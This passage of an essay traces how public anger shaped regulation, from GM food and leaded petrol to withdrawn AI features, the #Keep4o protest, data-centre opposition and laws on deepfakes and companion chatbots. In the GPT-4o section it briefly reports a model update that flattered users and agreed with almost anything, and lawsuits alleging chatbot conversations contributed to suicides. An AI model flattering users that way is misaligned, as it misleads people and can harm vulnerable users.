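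Critics of the backlash say it caused large losses. Schurman and Munro report in *Fighting for the Future of Food* that American maize growers claimed to be losing about $300 million a year in exports, and that several of the world's largest firms cut back or sold their agricultural divisions. The most serious claim is about Golden Rice, which scientists modified to supply vitamin A. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because of delays in introducing the rice. Their figure assumes it was ready to plant in the early 2000s, which is doubtful because breeders were still working on its yields years later.

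Shoppers' anger over GM food faded while the law remained in place. Supermarkets had promised not to sell pork, poultry or eggs from animals raised on GM feed. Asda dropped that promise in 2010, and by 2013 every large chain except Waitrose had followed, with no visible reaction from customers. GM soya oil had been on sale throughout, and its distributors said labelling made no difference to sales.

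In 2026 the EU loosened its rules for gene-edited plants. Breeders alter the DNA of these plants at chosen points, without adding genes from species that could not interbreed with them. The EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that the GM law of 2001 covered such plants. The European Parliament and Council's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides them into two categories. Category 1 plants have a limited number of changes, also limited in size, that could have arisen in nature or through conventional breeding. The law will treat these as ordinary plants. Category 2 covers all other gene-edited plants, including any edited to tolerate weedkiller or produce a known insecticide, and stays under the GM rules.

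The new rules apply from 17 July 2028. Plants with genes from unrelated species remain under the old law, which has constrained them for more than twenty years. This is one of the strongest results of any backlash examined so far, even though the evidence of harm is among the weakest.

### Lead in petrol

Tetraethyl lead, an additive that stopped engines from knocking, went on sale in Ohio in February 1923. An early outcry followed in October 1924, after five workers died and dozens fell ill at a New Jersey refinery that was making the additive. Newspapers wrote about "loony gas", and New York City banned leaded gasoline. The manufacturer suspended sales in 1925 while a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General investigated.

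The committee examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, over a few months. It found no good grounds for a ban, though it warned that longer exposure might reveal damage. Sales resumed in 1926, and Americans bought leaded petrol for another seventy years. The lead industry paid for most of the research on the fuel's safety until the 1960s.

Scientists reopened the question. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had found lead contamination everywhere while measuring the age of the Earth, estimated that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman reported that schoolchildren with high lead levels in their shed milk teeth scored about 4.5 points lower on an IQ test than those with low levels.

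No parent could notice a loss of 4.5 IQ points, since nobody knows what a child would have scored otherwise, but it matters a great deal across a population. If scores are normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about 2.3 per cent of children score below 70. Lowering every score by 4.5 points raises the share to about 4.5 per cent, an extra 22,000 children in every million.

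Public anger played a part in the removal of lead from petrol, but people were angry about smog, which they could see. The Clean Air Act of 1970 prompted carmakers to fit catalytic converters. Lead ruins these, so the EPA made larger filling stations sell unleaded petrol from 1974. It also ordered a gradual cut in lead on health grounds, which the industry fought in court until 1976. EPA surveys in the early 1980s found that more than one in ten cars that needed unleaded were running on leaded fuel, which was cheaper.

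A national health survey found that the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37 per cent between 1976 and 1980, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre, as refiners used less lead in petrol. American health authorities now recommend follow-up for any child above 3.5. The EPA cut the amount of lead permitted in petrol by about 90 per cent in 1985–86, and a ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect in 1996. Britain had a public campaign against leaded petrol in the early 1980s, but it came more than fifty years after the fuel arrived, and the campaigners were publicising what scientists had already found.

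*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates that lead lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 each. The total is rough because it relies on childhood exposure modelled from petrol use and later blood surveys, but even a tenth of it would far exceed any demonstrated harm from GM food.

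### What a safety test leaves out

Defenders of public anger can reply that the GM dispute was never only about safety. Tesco also said that the great majority of its customers wanted a choice, and someone can want to refuse a food without believing it is poisonous. In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues argued more broadly, against Sunstein, that disputes over risk are partly disputes between cultural values, which cost-benefit analysis leaves out. They conceded that leaving them out may be the best argument for such analysis, because it keeps the law out of a divisive quarrel.

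The British public also had reason to distrust the government's assurance that GM food was safe, even though it turned out to be right. The government had wrongly told them that beef was safe, and in January 1999 about a quarter of British newspaper articles on GM food mentioned BSE.

The new European law addresses some of these objections more fully than others. Anyone seeking category 1 status must disclose the patents they know of, which responds to the fear that a few companies will control the seed supply. Any promise to license those patents is voluntary, however. Seed packets must carry a label and organic farmers may not use the plants, but the food itself needs no label. One reason the law gives for a separate regime is that laboratories cannot always tell edited DNA from natural DNA. That is a weak reason for leaving shoppers uninformed, because no laboratory test can fully confirm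 that food is organic either, so inspectors certify it from records. From 2028, shoppers who want to avoid gene-edited food will mostly have to buy organic.

Anger can also prompt the research that settles a question. Amid the dispute over GM crops, the British government delayed commercial planting and ran trials on about 200 fields. The results, published in 2003, showed that GM beet and oilseed rape left less food for wildlife than conventional varieties did, because farmers could kill more of the weeds. GM maize left more food than conventional maize. The effect on wildlife was real, but it was not what had frightened shoppers. A government conservation body had asked for a delay in 1998, before the outcry, so public anger was only part of the reason for the delay and the trials.

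Leaded petrol shows how public anger can stop tracking real harm. Anger in 1924 led to an inquiry within months, but that was too soon to detect a slow poison, and the committee's cautious verdict helped reassure the public for decades.

Regulators can therefore treat a large number of complaints as good evidence that a product intrudes on people or that they distrust whoever is behind it, and should answer those complaints even when the product is safe. They should not treat a lack of complaints as evidence of safety. The FTC found its telemarketing problem by reading a complaint database, but lead would never have appeared in one, and neither would the feared AI harms that people could not notice themselves. Finding the harm from lead took blood surveys, measurements of children's teeth and researchers whom the industry did not pay.

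## What have AI companies changed when users objected?

People object to AI products, much as they objected to sales calls, when they notice that a product has reached them uninvited. On 7 July 2026 Meta, which owns Instagram, launched Muse Image, an AI model that makes pictures from written requests and photographs. One feature let anyone type the username of an adult's public Instagram account and put that person in a new picture. People objected, and Meta withdrew the feature on 10 July.

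### Three days of Muse Image

Meta included public accounts in its AI image maker by default, so their owners had to find a setting and turn it off. Meta did not notify people when strangers used their likenesses, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). A CNET reporter put a colleague's face on a pirate in less than a minute, and the colleague did not know until someone told her, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown*.

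People complained about the default setting of Meta's AI image feature, which anybody could check in their own settings. Few could have complained about a particular picture. Instructions for opting out spread on social media. The consumer group Public Citizen called the feature an invasion of privacy, and the talent agency CAA demanded that Meta get people's consent first. On 9 July the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged all Instagram users to opt out. The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026) quotes the union's view that only a clear opt-in would be acceptable.

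Performers gave this protest an advantage that households had lacked against telemarketers. Most Instagram users had little to lose, but actors earn their living from their faces and already had a union and agents to speak for them. Olson's theory predicts that a small group with a lot at stake will organise, and here that group campaigned on behalf of everyone else.

Meta at first pointed to protections against violent, sexual or defamatory pictures of real people. On the afternoon of 10 July, it updated its launch announcement, *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), to say that the feature had "missed the mark" and was no longer available.

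Meta kept the rest of Muse Image available in its AI assistant, in WhatsApp chats and through more than 30 new effects for Instagram Stories, and still planned to bring it to Facebook, Messenger and advertisers. Because the tool accepts uploaded photographs, someone could presumably still save a picture from a public account and upload it. That takes longer, and the person can no longer assume that Meta has arranged permission. PPC Land noted that Meta did not disclose how many pictures people had made or how many accounts they had used.

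Like Lotus and Intel, Meta gave up something new that earned it little. It did not extend the retreat to its advertising business, which had a similar problem with defaults. In June 2026 the outdoor retailer REI discovered that Meta had enrolled it in an AI image tool without its knowledge. The tool had altered a photograph of a bicycle, and the deformed result ran on Instagram for about a week. By the end of March, more than 8 million advertisers were using at least one of Meta's AI tools for making ads, twice as many as about four months earlier.

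By late November, people could again make pictures of others by typing a username, this time in Meta's AI app and its video app, Vibes, but on quite different terms. According to Meta's *How to create images and videos of yourself or others*, the person depicted must first add photographs of their own face and choose who may use them: nobody else, followers they approve, followers they follow back, or everyone. They are notified when somebody uses their likeness and can delete the result. This is close to what CAA had asked for. Meta does not say when it introduced these terms, so the protest may have produced them or only sped up an existing plan.

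### Withdrawn features tend to return on better terms

That same month, an AI tool in Google Earth lasted a single day. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) discusses it alongside Meta's Instagram feature.

The Google tool let people edit satellite images by describing the change they wanted. Google had imagined planners and historians using it, but users quickly made fake images of disasters, military bases and war at real places, according to Fortune (2026). Google had kept these images out of the main Google Earth view and added watermarks, but this did not satisfy the journalists and amateur investigators who use satellite photographs to check claims about wars. Jake Godin of the investigative group Bellingcat said in Michigan Public's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) that satellite images had been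 a fairly safe way to verify an event because they were hard to fake.

Google said it was "rolling back" its satellite image editor while it built stronger safeguards, according to Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026). Before the tool existed, people could already make similar fakes by taking an image from Google Earth and editing it with Google's AI. Early in the war with Iran, Iranian media ran fake pictures of a damaged American base in Bahrain that had apparently been made this way. Withdrawing the tool made fakes slightly less convenient to produce and spared Google the embarrassment of having a tool for making them in its own map.

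In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that would save a picture of the screen every few seconds so that people could search for anything they had seen. Microsoft planned to turn it on by default on a new class of computers that June. Security researchers found that Recall stored text from the screen, including any passwords or bank details, in an unencrypted database that malicious software could copy. Within three weeks of the announcement, Microsoft made Recall opt-in and promised to encrypt the database. A week later it postponed the release.

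Recall became publicly available in April 2025 and is off by default. This protects the computer's owner, but if the owner turns Recall on, it can save other people's messages without their consent. In May 2025, the messaging app Signal therefore began blocking screenshots by default on Windows.

Apple suspended its AI summaries of iPhone news alerts in January 2025, after the BBC complained that some were false. Creative Bloq cites two examples from the complaint, including a false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an American insurance executive, had shot himself. Apple brought the summaries back that September, asking users whether they wanted them and warning that a summary might change a headline's meaning.

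| Feature | Company's first response | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Delayed, June 2024 | Released April 2025 as an opt-in |
| Apple's news summaries | Suspended, January 2025 | Returned September 2025 with a choice and a warning |
| Pictures from public Instagram accounts | Withdrawn, July 2026 | Pictures of other people available by November 2026 with their permission |
| AI editing in Google Earth | Withdrawn, July 2026 | Google promised stronger safeguards |

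In the first three cases, the company later offered much the same ability but asked someone's permission first. This was a gain, because people's choices depend heavily on the default. Facebook's retreat over Beacon achieved less, because shops kept reporting their customers' purchases out of sight. But none of these companies' decisions bound any other company. Microsoft faced a backlash in 2024 over switching on an intrusive AI feature by default, and two years later Meta still switched one on for everyone.

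These cases are also the ones that made headlines. Companies added AI to search engines, office software and phones throughout the period, and most of it stayed.

### The protest to bring back GPT-4o

Some of the angriest AI users have wanted a company to bring back a model it had withdrawn. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 as the standard model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to an older one, GPT-4o. Within hours, thousands of people were protesting under the hashtag #Keep4o. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others thought of it as a friend.

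Lai (2026) studied the protest in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, a paper for CHI, the main academic conference on how people use computers. The study covered 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag between 6 and 14 August, from only 381 accounts. Two researchers checked every post for ten themes and agreed closely. About 27 per cent of posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, about 13 per cent described depending on it for work, and 6 per cent did both. Most posts fitted none of the ten themes.

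One user complained of losing the ability "to pick who I talk to", and Lai suspected that this loss of choice had turned private disappointment into a protest about rights. Lai tested this using lists of phrases. The first was used to score each post from 0 to 3 for how strongly it described losing a choice, with words such as "forced" scoring highest. The second identified language about rights, consent and having a say, and the third identified expressions of grief and betrayal.

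| How strongly the post described losing a choice | Posts | Share using the language of rights | Share using the language of attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all or indirectly | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Explicitly | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| As something forced on users | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

The jump in the bottom row is based on 16 posts, and the average account posted four times, so a few people could have written most of them. Lai calls the result suggestive. The two measures also overlap in meaning, because saying that a company forced a change on you is close to complaining about your rights. Everyone in the sample had joined the protest, so the posts can show how protesters talked but not what made them protest. Finding that out would require comparing them with users who were equally disappointed but kept quiet.

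The study is more persuasive on why so few people talked of moving to a rival. People who believed their companion existed only inside GPT-4o couldn't leave without losing it for good. That is a form of lock-in, even though no friends or photographs tied them to ChatGPT.

When users objected to the removal of GPT-4o, OpenAI restored it within days as an option for paying customers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever removed it again. The concession was small, since OpenAI only had to keep running an existing model and GPT-5 remained the default.

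OpenAI's reversal on GPT-4o lasted six months. At the end of January 2026 the company announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day. That figure understates the model's popularity, since only subscribers could choose it. They made up roughly one in eighteen of ChatGPT's users, so the share among subscribers was probably nearer 2 per cent. Even so, the protesters were a small minority, and a second wave of objections did not prevent the removal.

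It is harder to judge whether OpenAI should have listened to users than it was for Muse Image. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. The same tendency may have produced some of the warmth that people missed in August. By the time OpenAI retired the model, several families had sued, alleging that long conversations with it had contributed to suicides. Counting only posts on X would have captured the views of people who missed GPT-4o but not of those it had harmed.

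### Chinese users whose companions disappeared

A new regulation in China set off a similar revolt. On 10 April 2026, five government agencies issued rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. The rules took effect on 15 July and ban companies from inducing emotional dependence and from offering virtual partners or relatives to minors. They also cover users' right to copy their data, notice before a service ends, and ways to appeal.

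Companies responded very differently, as the dates collected by Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *When AI Companions Disappear* show.

| Service | Characters that users had created | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | Removed on 30 June | Users told to copy their conversations beforehand |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | Removed on 15 July | Records viewable until 15 October |
| Qianwen (Alibaba) | Removed by 15 July | Users told to copy or export conversations beforehand |
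| Maoxiang (ByteDance) | Still available | Limits for minors and reminders after two hours |
| Xingye | Still available | Closed to minors from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. |

The rules did not order anyone to delete companions, and the researchers caution that timing alone can't prove the rules caused the removals. Still, the rules seem likely to have influenced them. A company with many other products may find it cheaper to close a small, risky service than to make it comply, and then the people the rules were meant to protect lose the service.

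The researchers collected public posts from RedNote, a Chinese social network with around 400 million monthly users, between 10 April and 10 August. A language model narrowed 4,035 posts to 1,556 that seemed relevant, and it was right on about 94.5 per cent of 200 posts the team had labelled themselves. The researchers sampled 120 posts, but only 89 were still online when they returned to collect the comments. They sorted those posts, along with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies, using 21 codes. Ten of the 56 posts from before the shutdown had disappeared, compared with 14 of the 34 from after it, so the study may miss some of what people said once their companions were gone.

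Many users first tried to save the relationship. They exported conversations, moved characters to other apps or tried to run a model on their own computers, and strangers shared guides and tools. Users often found the copied character unconvincing. One person said the companion's manner had changed after the move and compared this to losing a lover a second time.

Users who protested had to decide whom to blame. One user argued that if the rules had really forced ByteDance to shut down Doubao's characters, its other app, Maoxiang, should have faced restrictions too. The user suspected ByteDance of pushing people from one app to the other and urged them not to switch. A commenter answered that Maoxiang had different safeguards and was meant for role-play. Others proposed flooding Maoxiang with bad reviews to put pressure on ByteDance. Maoxiang's users objected that this would endanger their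 companions to avenge someone else's, and some people feared that any fight would draw the authorities' attention to the remaining services.

Beyond the boycotts, users complained to the companies, consumer protection agencies and telecoms regulators, and some talked of going to court. One user who wanted a refund found that the contact channel had closed. Some said they would have accepted identity checks or a reasonable fee to keep an existing companion. The study does not show that any company restored a service in response, and it was not designed to measure whether the tactics worked.

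Both protests called for a company to keep an AI product running. A count of angry posts about AI would include them with the objections to Muse Image, although these users wanted more of the product they had and less interference with it.

### Slop and the off switch

By 2025 people were using the word "slop" for the low-quality AI pictures, videos and text filling their feeds. Li and Banks (2026) open *Defective, Amplified, Contested* with a 60-second AI video of a lovelorn ginger cat, which has 186.5 million views. They analysed 516 posts and comments from six Reddit communities, written between January 2023 and October 2025, to learn what ordinary users mean by the word.

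Users pointed to merged bodies, misspelt signs and plots that made no sense. They also objected to what the videos showed, especially cruelty to animals. Some blamed platforms for pushing slop at them. Others found it entertaining, or argued that good AI work should not count as slop. Li and Banks conclude that disagreement among its audience is part of what defines slop. Three of the six communities exist to discuss AI content or its failures, so their members probably feel more strongly about it than the average viewer.

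AI slop is harder to block than pop-ups. A browser only had to check whether the user had clicked, but a platform that wants to remove slop has to judge quality, and its users disagree about that. Platforms have mostly settled for identifying AI-generated content and letting users see less of it, which is easier. Pinterest and TikTok both added settings for this in late 2025.

Even filtering out AI videos for users who don't want them is difficult. A platform may rely on uploaders to declare that a video came from AI, on its own detection software, or on a signed record of how the file was made, which a screenshot can strip out. If 30 of every 100 videos in a feed come from AI and the platform recognises 20 of them, someone who asks to see none will still get 10 in every 80, or one in eight.

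Platforms also have mixed motives. YouTube's chief executive called managing slop a priority for 2026, while YouTube was adding Google's own video generator to its short-video service. TikTok labels AI content but pays creators largely based on views. Facebook's vice-president of product has said Facebook treats slop the same as anything people make. Spotify, which removed 75 million spam tracks, faced complaints from artists as well as listeners. Snapchat and LinkedIn were also turning against slop by August 2026, according to Stan.

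Off switches for AI features are easier to build because a company knows exactly which features it added. In December 2025, Mozilla's new head said that its Firefox browser would become an AI browser. Many users objected that they had chosen Firefox to avoid that sort of thing. Mozilla promised a single off switch, and in February 2026 it released one that blocks all of the browser's generative AI features, including any added later. The next month, Microsoft said it would remove some Copilot assistant buttons from Windows programs such as Notepad and Photos.

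Firefox's switch goes further than the other concessions because it also covers future features. But it is still an opt-out, and it does nothing about AI content on websites. The filters on TikTok and Pinterest are also opt-outs, so the feed stays the same for anyone who never opens the settings. Companies give up little with this compromise, since the people who dislike AI enough to look for the switch stop complaining and everyone else keeps the default.

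### Did boycotts cost AI companies anything?

In early 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT began urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. It first objected to a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife to a political committee that supports President Trump. The campaign grew much larger at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon just as the government was cutting off Anthropic, a rival that had refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

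By early March the organisers claimed 1.5 million participants. That number included people who had signed up on the campaign's website or shared its message, so it isn't a count of cancelled subscriptions. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that American removals of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 per cent from one day to the next. The rise was from a low base, since very few people delete a popular app on a normal day, and deleting the app doesn't cancel a subscription.

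OpenAI's own figures hardly changed between 27 February, when it reported 900 million weekly users and 50 million subscribers, and 31 March, when it reported more than 900 million and more than 50 million. By then its revenue was about $2 billion a month. If all 1.5 million participants had been paying $20 a month and had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost 3 per cent of its subscribers and $30 million a month, about 1.5 per cent of its revenue. New customers and rounding could easily hide a loss of that size, so some people may well have left, but the figures are not consistent with the kind of collapse that the campaign's supporters hoped for.

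Leaving ChatGPT was much easier than leaving Facebook, because chatbot users don't need their friends to move with them. Many people tried a rival, and Anthropic's Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store that weekend. They were switching to another chatbot, so even a far more successful boycott would have reduced OpenAI's income without reducing the use of AI.

OpenAI amended the Pentagon agreement within days, adding language against the deliberate surveillance of Americans, and Altman admitted that the original deal had looked opportunistic. Customers had pressed him to change it, but so had OpenAI's own employees, who could stop building the models.

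## Has public anger about AI led to law?

Since 2025, American legislators have passed several laws that address complaints about AI. These laws apply more widely than OpenAI's amendment to its Pentagon agreement, which didn't require any other company to change. Over the same period, politicians in Washington and Brussels have tried to cancel, postpone or loosen other AI rules.

### How worried are people about AI?

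Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more excited, more concerned, or equally both. In June 2026, 52 per cent of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited, and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. McClain and Park (2026) describe the trend in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

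| More concerned than excited | All adults | Ages 18–29 | Ages 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 41% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 43% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 52% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 47% |

Nearly all the rise came between 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT became famous. The total has since stayed level, largely because young people have grown more worried while people in their fifties and early sixties have grown less so. Expected job losses may explain some of the change among the young. In 2026, 73 per cent of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61 per cent in 2024.

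Opinion in Switzerland shifted at about the same time. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed 1,514 people early in 2022 and another 1,488 in the summer of 2023. They asked how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each of seven decisions, such as choosing whom to interview for a job, granting a loan or releasing a prisoner. Across the seven, answers of "not acceptable at all" rose from 24 to 30 per cent. The share who thought a human should decide without any help from AI rose from 18 to 26 per cent.

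Two surveys 17 months apart can't show that ChatGPT caused the change. None of the seven decisions involves a chatbot, so if ChatGPT was responsible, it must have changed how people felt about AI in general. People with university degrees hardly changed their views, while those with less education became more critical.

Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, a median of 34 per cent of people were more concerned than excited, according to eWeek's *Americans Most Worried About AI’s Global Impact*. GZERO Media (2026) describes a June 2026 report in which people in the United States and Canada were the most likely to think AI would make society worse, followed by those in France, Britain and Germany. Nigerians were the most hopeful, ahead of people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. Worry about work is more widespread. *Globally, More People Expect AI to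 Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports pessimism about jobs and inequality across 37 countries, along with a mixture of concern and excitement about the technology.

### Wanting a rule and voting for one

Large majorities of Americans support rules for AI when pollsters propose them. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) found that 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and that 74 per cent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders.

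Few people rank AI among their top political priorities, though. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports a survey by Navigator Research, which advises progressive politicians. Asked to name priorities for the president and Congress, 16 per cent of Americans chose AI, compared with 60 per cent for the cost of living. The share choosing AI had more than doubled since the previous December. A legislator who ignores the 86 per cent therefore risks losing far fewer votes than that number suggests.

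The exit polls from the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 seem to contradict this, but the two kinds of question measure different things. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which AI runs, were a major factor for more than half of voters, and Reason ran the headline *It was a data center election after all* (2026). A voter asked about one subject at a time can call prices, health care and data centres all major, and CBS says data centres were not the most crucial issue. Data centres also arouse a kind of anger that AI in general does not.

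### Neighbours against data centres

In 2024 a developer proposed a $1.5 billion data centre in Peculiar, Missouri, a town of fewer than 6,000 people near Kansas City. Residents formed a group called Don't Dump Data on Peculiar, and that October the town's aldermen removed data centres from the zoning code, which ended the project.

Similar fights spread quickly. Data Center Watch, a tracking project run by an AI security company, counted $18 billion of projects blocked and $46 billion delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. The energy news site Heatmap counted at least 25 projects cancelled after local opposition in 2025, about four times as many as in 2024. These totals are rough because a developer may drop a project for several reasons at once. By May 2026, dozens of local governments had temporary bans, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Gallup poll finds strong opposition to local data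 centers* (2026). New York and Texas later paused permits for large data centres.

In November, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures on data centres, according to *Data Center Doldrums* (2026) by Alex Lundry, a pollster who built a website to track them. The side that wanted restrictions won 46, with 73 per cent of about 260,000 votes. CNBC, quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), counted 41 measures. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80 per cent voted to overturn four rezonings, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer. The one loss was in Harwood, North Dakota, where 430 people voted on a rule for large industrial projects and the question did not mention data centres.

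The 46-to-1 result overstates how much law the voters made. Ten of the measures were nonbinding, and seven in Maine were pauses. Most of the towns that voted were also places where someone already cared enough to put a question on the ballot. Still, pollsters have found high opposition almost everywhere they have asked.

| Poll, 2026 | Oppose a data centre in their area |
|---|---|
| Annenberg, February–March | 49% |
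| Gallup, March | 71% |
| Navigator, September | 58% |
| Annenberg, later in the year | 61% |

The gap between the two polls from early spring is too large to be chance. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that Gallup asked people whether they favoured or opposed "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence". Gallup offered four answers, two in favour and two opposed, with no neutral option, and almost everyone chose one. A poll with a neutral option would let undecided people avoid choosing a side, which may explain Annenberg's lower figure.

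Changes over time in one pollster's results are better evidence. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points while the public's wider views of AI stayed stable. In Navigator's surveys, opposition rose from 32 per cent to 58 per cent in nine months. Most Democrats, independents and Republicans were opposed, which counts against the suggestion that Americans can no longer be outraged by the same thing.

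In April, Gallup asked opponents of data centres why they objected. Half mentioned the resources that data centres use, with 18 per cent each naming water and energy. Others mentioned pollution, traffic or higher bills, and only a minority mentioned AI itself. Lundry concludes that the November election was about affordability, and that data centres were the part of the issue that voters could see. Gallup's results fit this less well. Opposition was 26 points higher among people who worried about the environment than among those who didn't, but only 8 points higher among those who worried about energy supply and prices. In Navigator's September survey, however, higher energy use and utility bills were the most common concern, ahead of water. Perhaps bills came to matter more over the summer, or perhaps people give different reasons when a pollster suggests them.

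The pressure came from people acting as neighbours of data centres, and little of it came from people acting as customers of AI companies, though many people are both. In Navigator's survey, 55 per cent of Americans used AI tools at least once a week and 58 per cent opposed a local data centre, so at least 13 per cent did both.

Olson's theory explains why neighbours succeeded where scattered consumers usually fail. A data centre's noise, land use and demand for water fall on one town, where a few thousand people have a lot at stake and already know one another. They can also win by persuading a town council. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds that Black environmental organisers have opposed data centres for years. In ten Ohio cities and villages, a bipartisan residents' movement called Conserve Ohio backed charter amendments against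 very large data centres, and all ten passed.

Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that a network of campaign groups funded by AI investors spent millions of dollars on the midterms but achieved little. Democrats won control of the Georgia commission that regulates electricity prices for the first time since 1996, after a campaign in which data centres' effect on bills was a leading issue. The incoming governors of Georgia, Maine and Texas had all called for a pause on data centre construction.

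These rules govern where a company may build data centers. A developer refused in Ohio can try Indiana, and an AI company can still serve residents of a town that rejected its data center by running its AI on computers elsewhere.

### Sexual deepfakes and the Take It Down Act

In October 2023 a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Aledo, Texas, used an AI tool to turn ordinary photographs of her into nude pictures and spread them on Snapchat. The pictures stayed up for months, until Senator Ted Cruz's office intervened. The same month, girls at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that boys had made similar pictures of them. Berry and Francesca Mani, one of the Westfield girls, each began campaigning with their mothers.

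Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, sponsored the Take It Down Act. The Senate passed it without a recorded vote and the House passed it by 409 to 2. President Trump, whose wife had campaigned for it, signed it on 19 May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. Offenders face up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, a rule the FTC enforces.

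Victims, their parents and advocacy groups pushed the law through. Customer pressure could not have worked, because the tools' customers were the people doing the harm. The campaign also faced weak opposition, since nobody wanted to defend the pictures and Meta, Snap and other large platforms endorsed the bill. The law requires little of AI companies because it punishes people for publishing the images but not for making them.

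Digital rights groups, including the EFF, objected that 48 hours is too short to check a request properly and that the Act sets no penalty for false requests, so platforms will delete lawful pictures to be safe. Victims also have to find the image themselves and ask each platform in turn to remove it. Households had the same trouble when each telemarketer kept its own do-not-call list, though the Act also creates a crime, which gives victims much more than the lists did.

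### Parents and companion chatbots

A companion chatbot is an AI program that plays a friend, partner or fictional character. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with a character on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October and then lobbied for a bill that State Senator Steve Padilla had introduced in California.

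Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed the bill, SB 243, in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Companies must have a procedure for responding when users talk about suicide, and must tell users that they are talking to a machine if users might reasonably think otherwise. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit pictures. People harmed by a violation can sue. New York had already required companion services to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind all users regularly that they are not talking to a human.

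The California law is weaker than its first draft, which would have restricted the unpredictable rewards that keep people chatting. Some children's groups withdrew their support over the changes. On the day he signed the law, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless the company could be confident they would not encourage self-harm or other dangerous behaviour. He said the bill might amount to a ban on young people using chatbots at all. Technology companies had lobbied hard against it.

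The parents' demands conflicted with those of the most vocal customers, who protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o and wanted their companions left alone. The parents were better placed to win because they were publicly named and had court documents and a loss that was hard to dismiss. They gave Wilson's politician looking for a cause a very clear one.

### Washington's attempts to overrule the states

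In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1. Governors and attorneys general of both parties had objected to it, as had child-safety groups and musicians worried about AI copies of their voices. That December, Republican leaders tried to add a similar provision to the annual defence bill but failed.

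President Trump then signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft a federal law to override them. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself. It also told the advisers not to propose overriding state laws on child safety or data centres, though they could still propose general reforms to building permits. Parents and neighbours had complained most loudly about those two subjects. The president may have made the exceptions because he thought Congress would not accept a law without them, but Congress had presumably heard the same complaints.

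Public anger has protected state AI laws from cancellation more reliably than it has produced a national law. Americans are also divided over whether they trust their government to regulate AI effectively. In Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, based on a 2025 survey, 44 per cent did and 47 per cent did not.

### Europe loosens its rules

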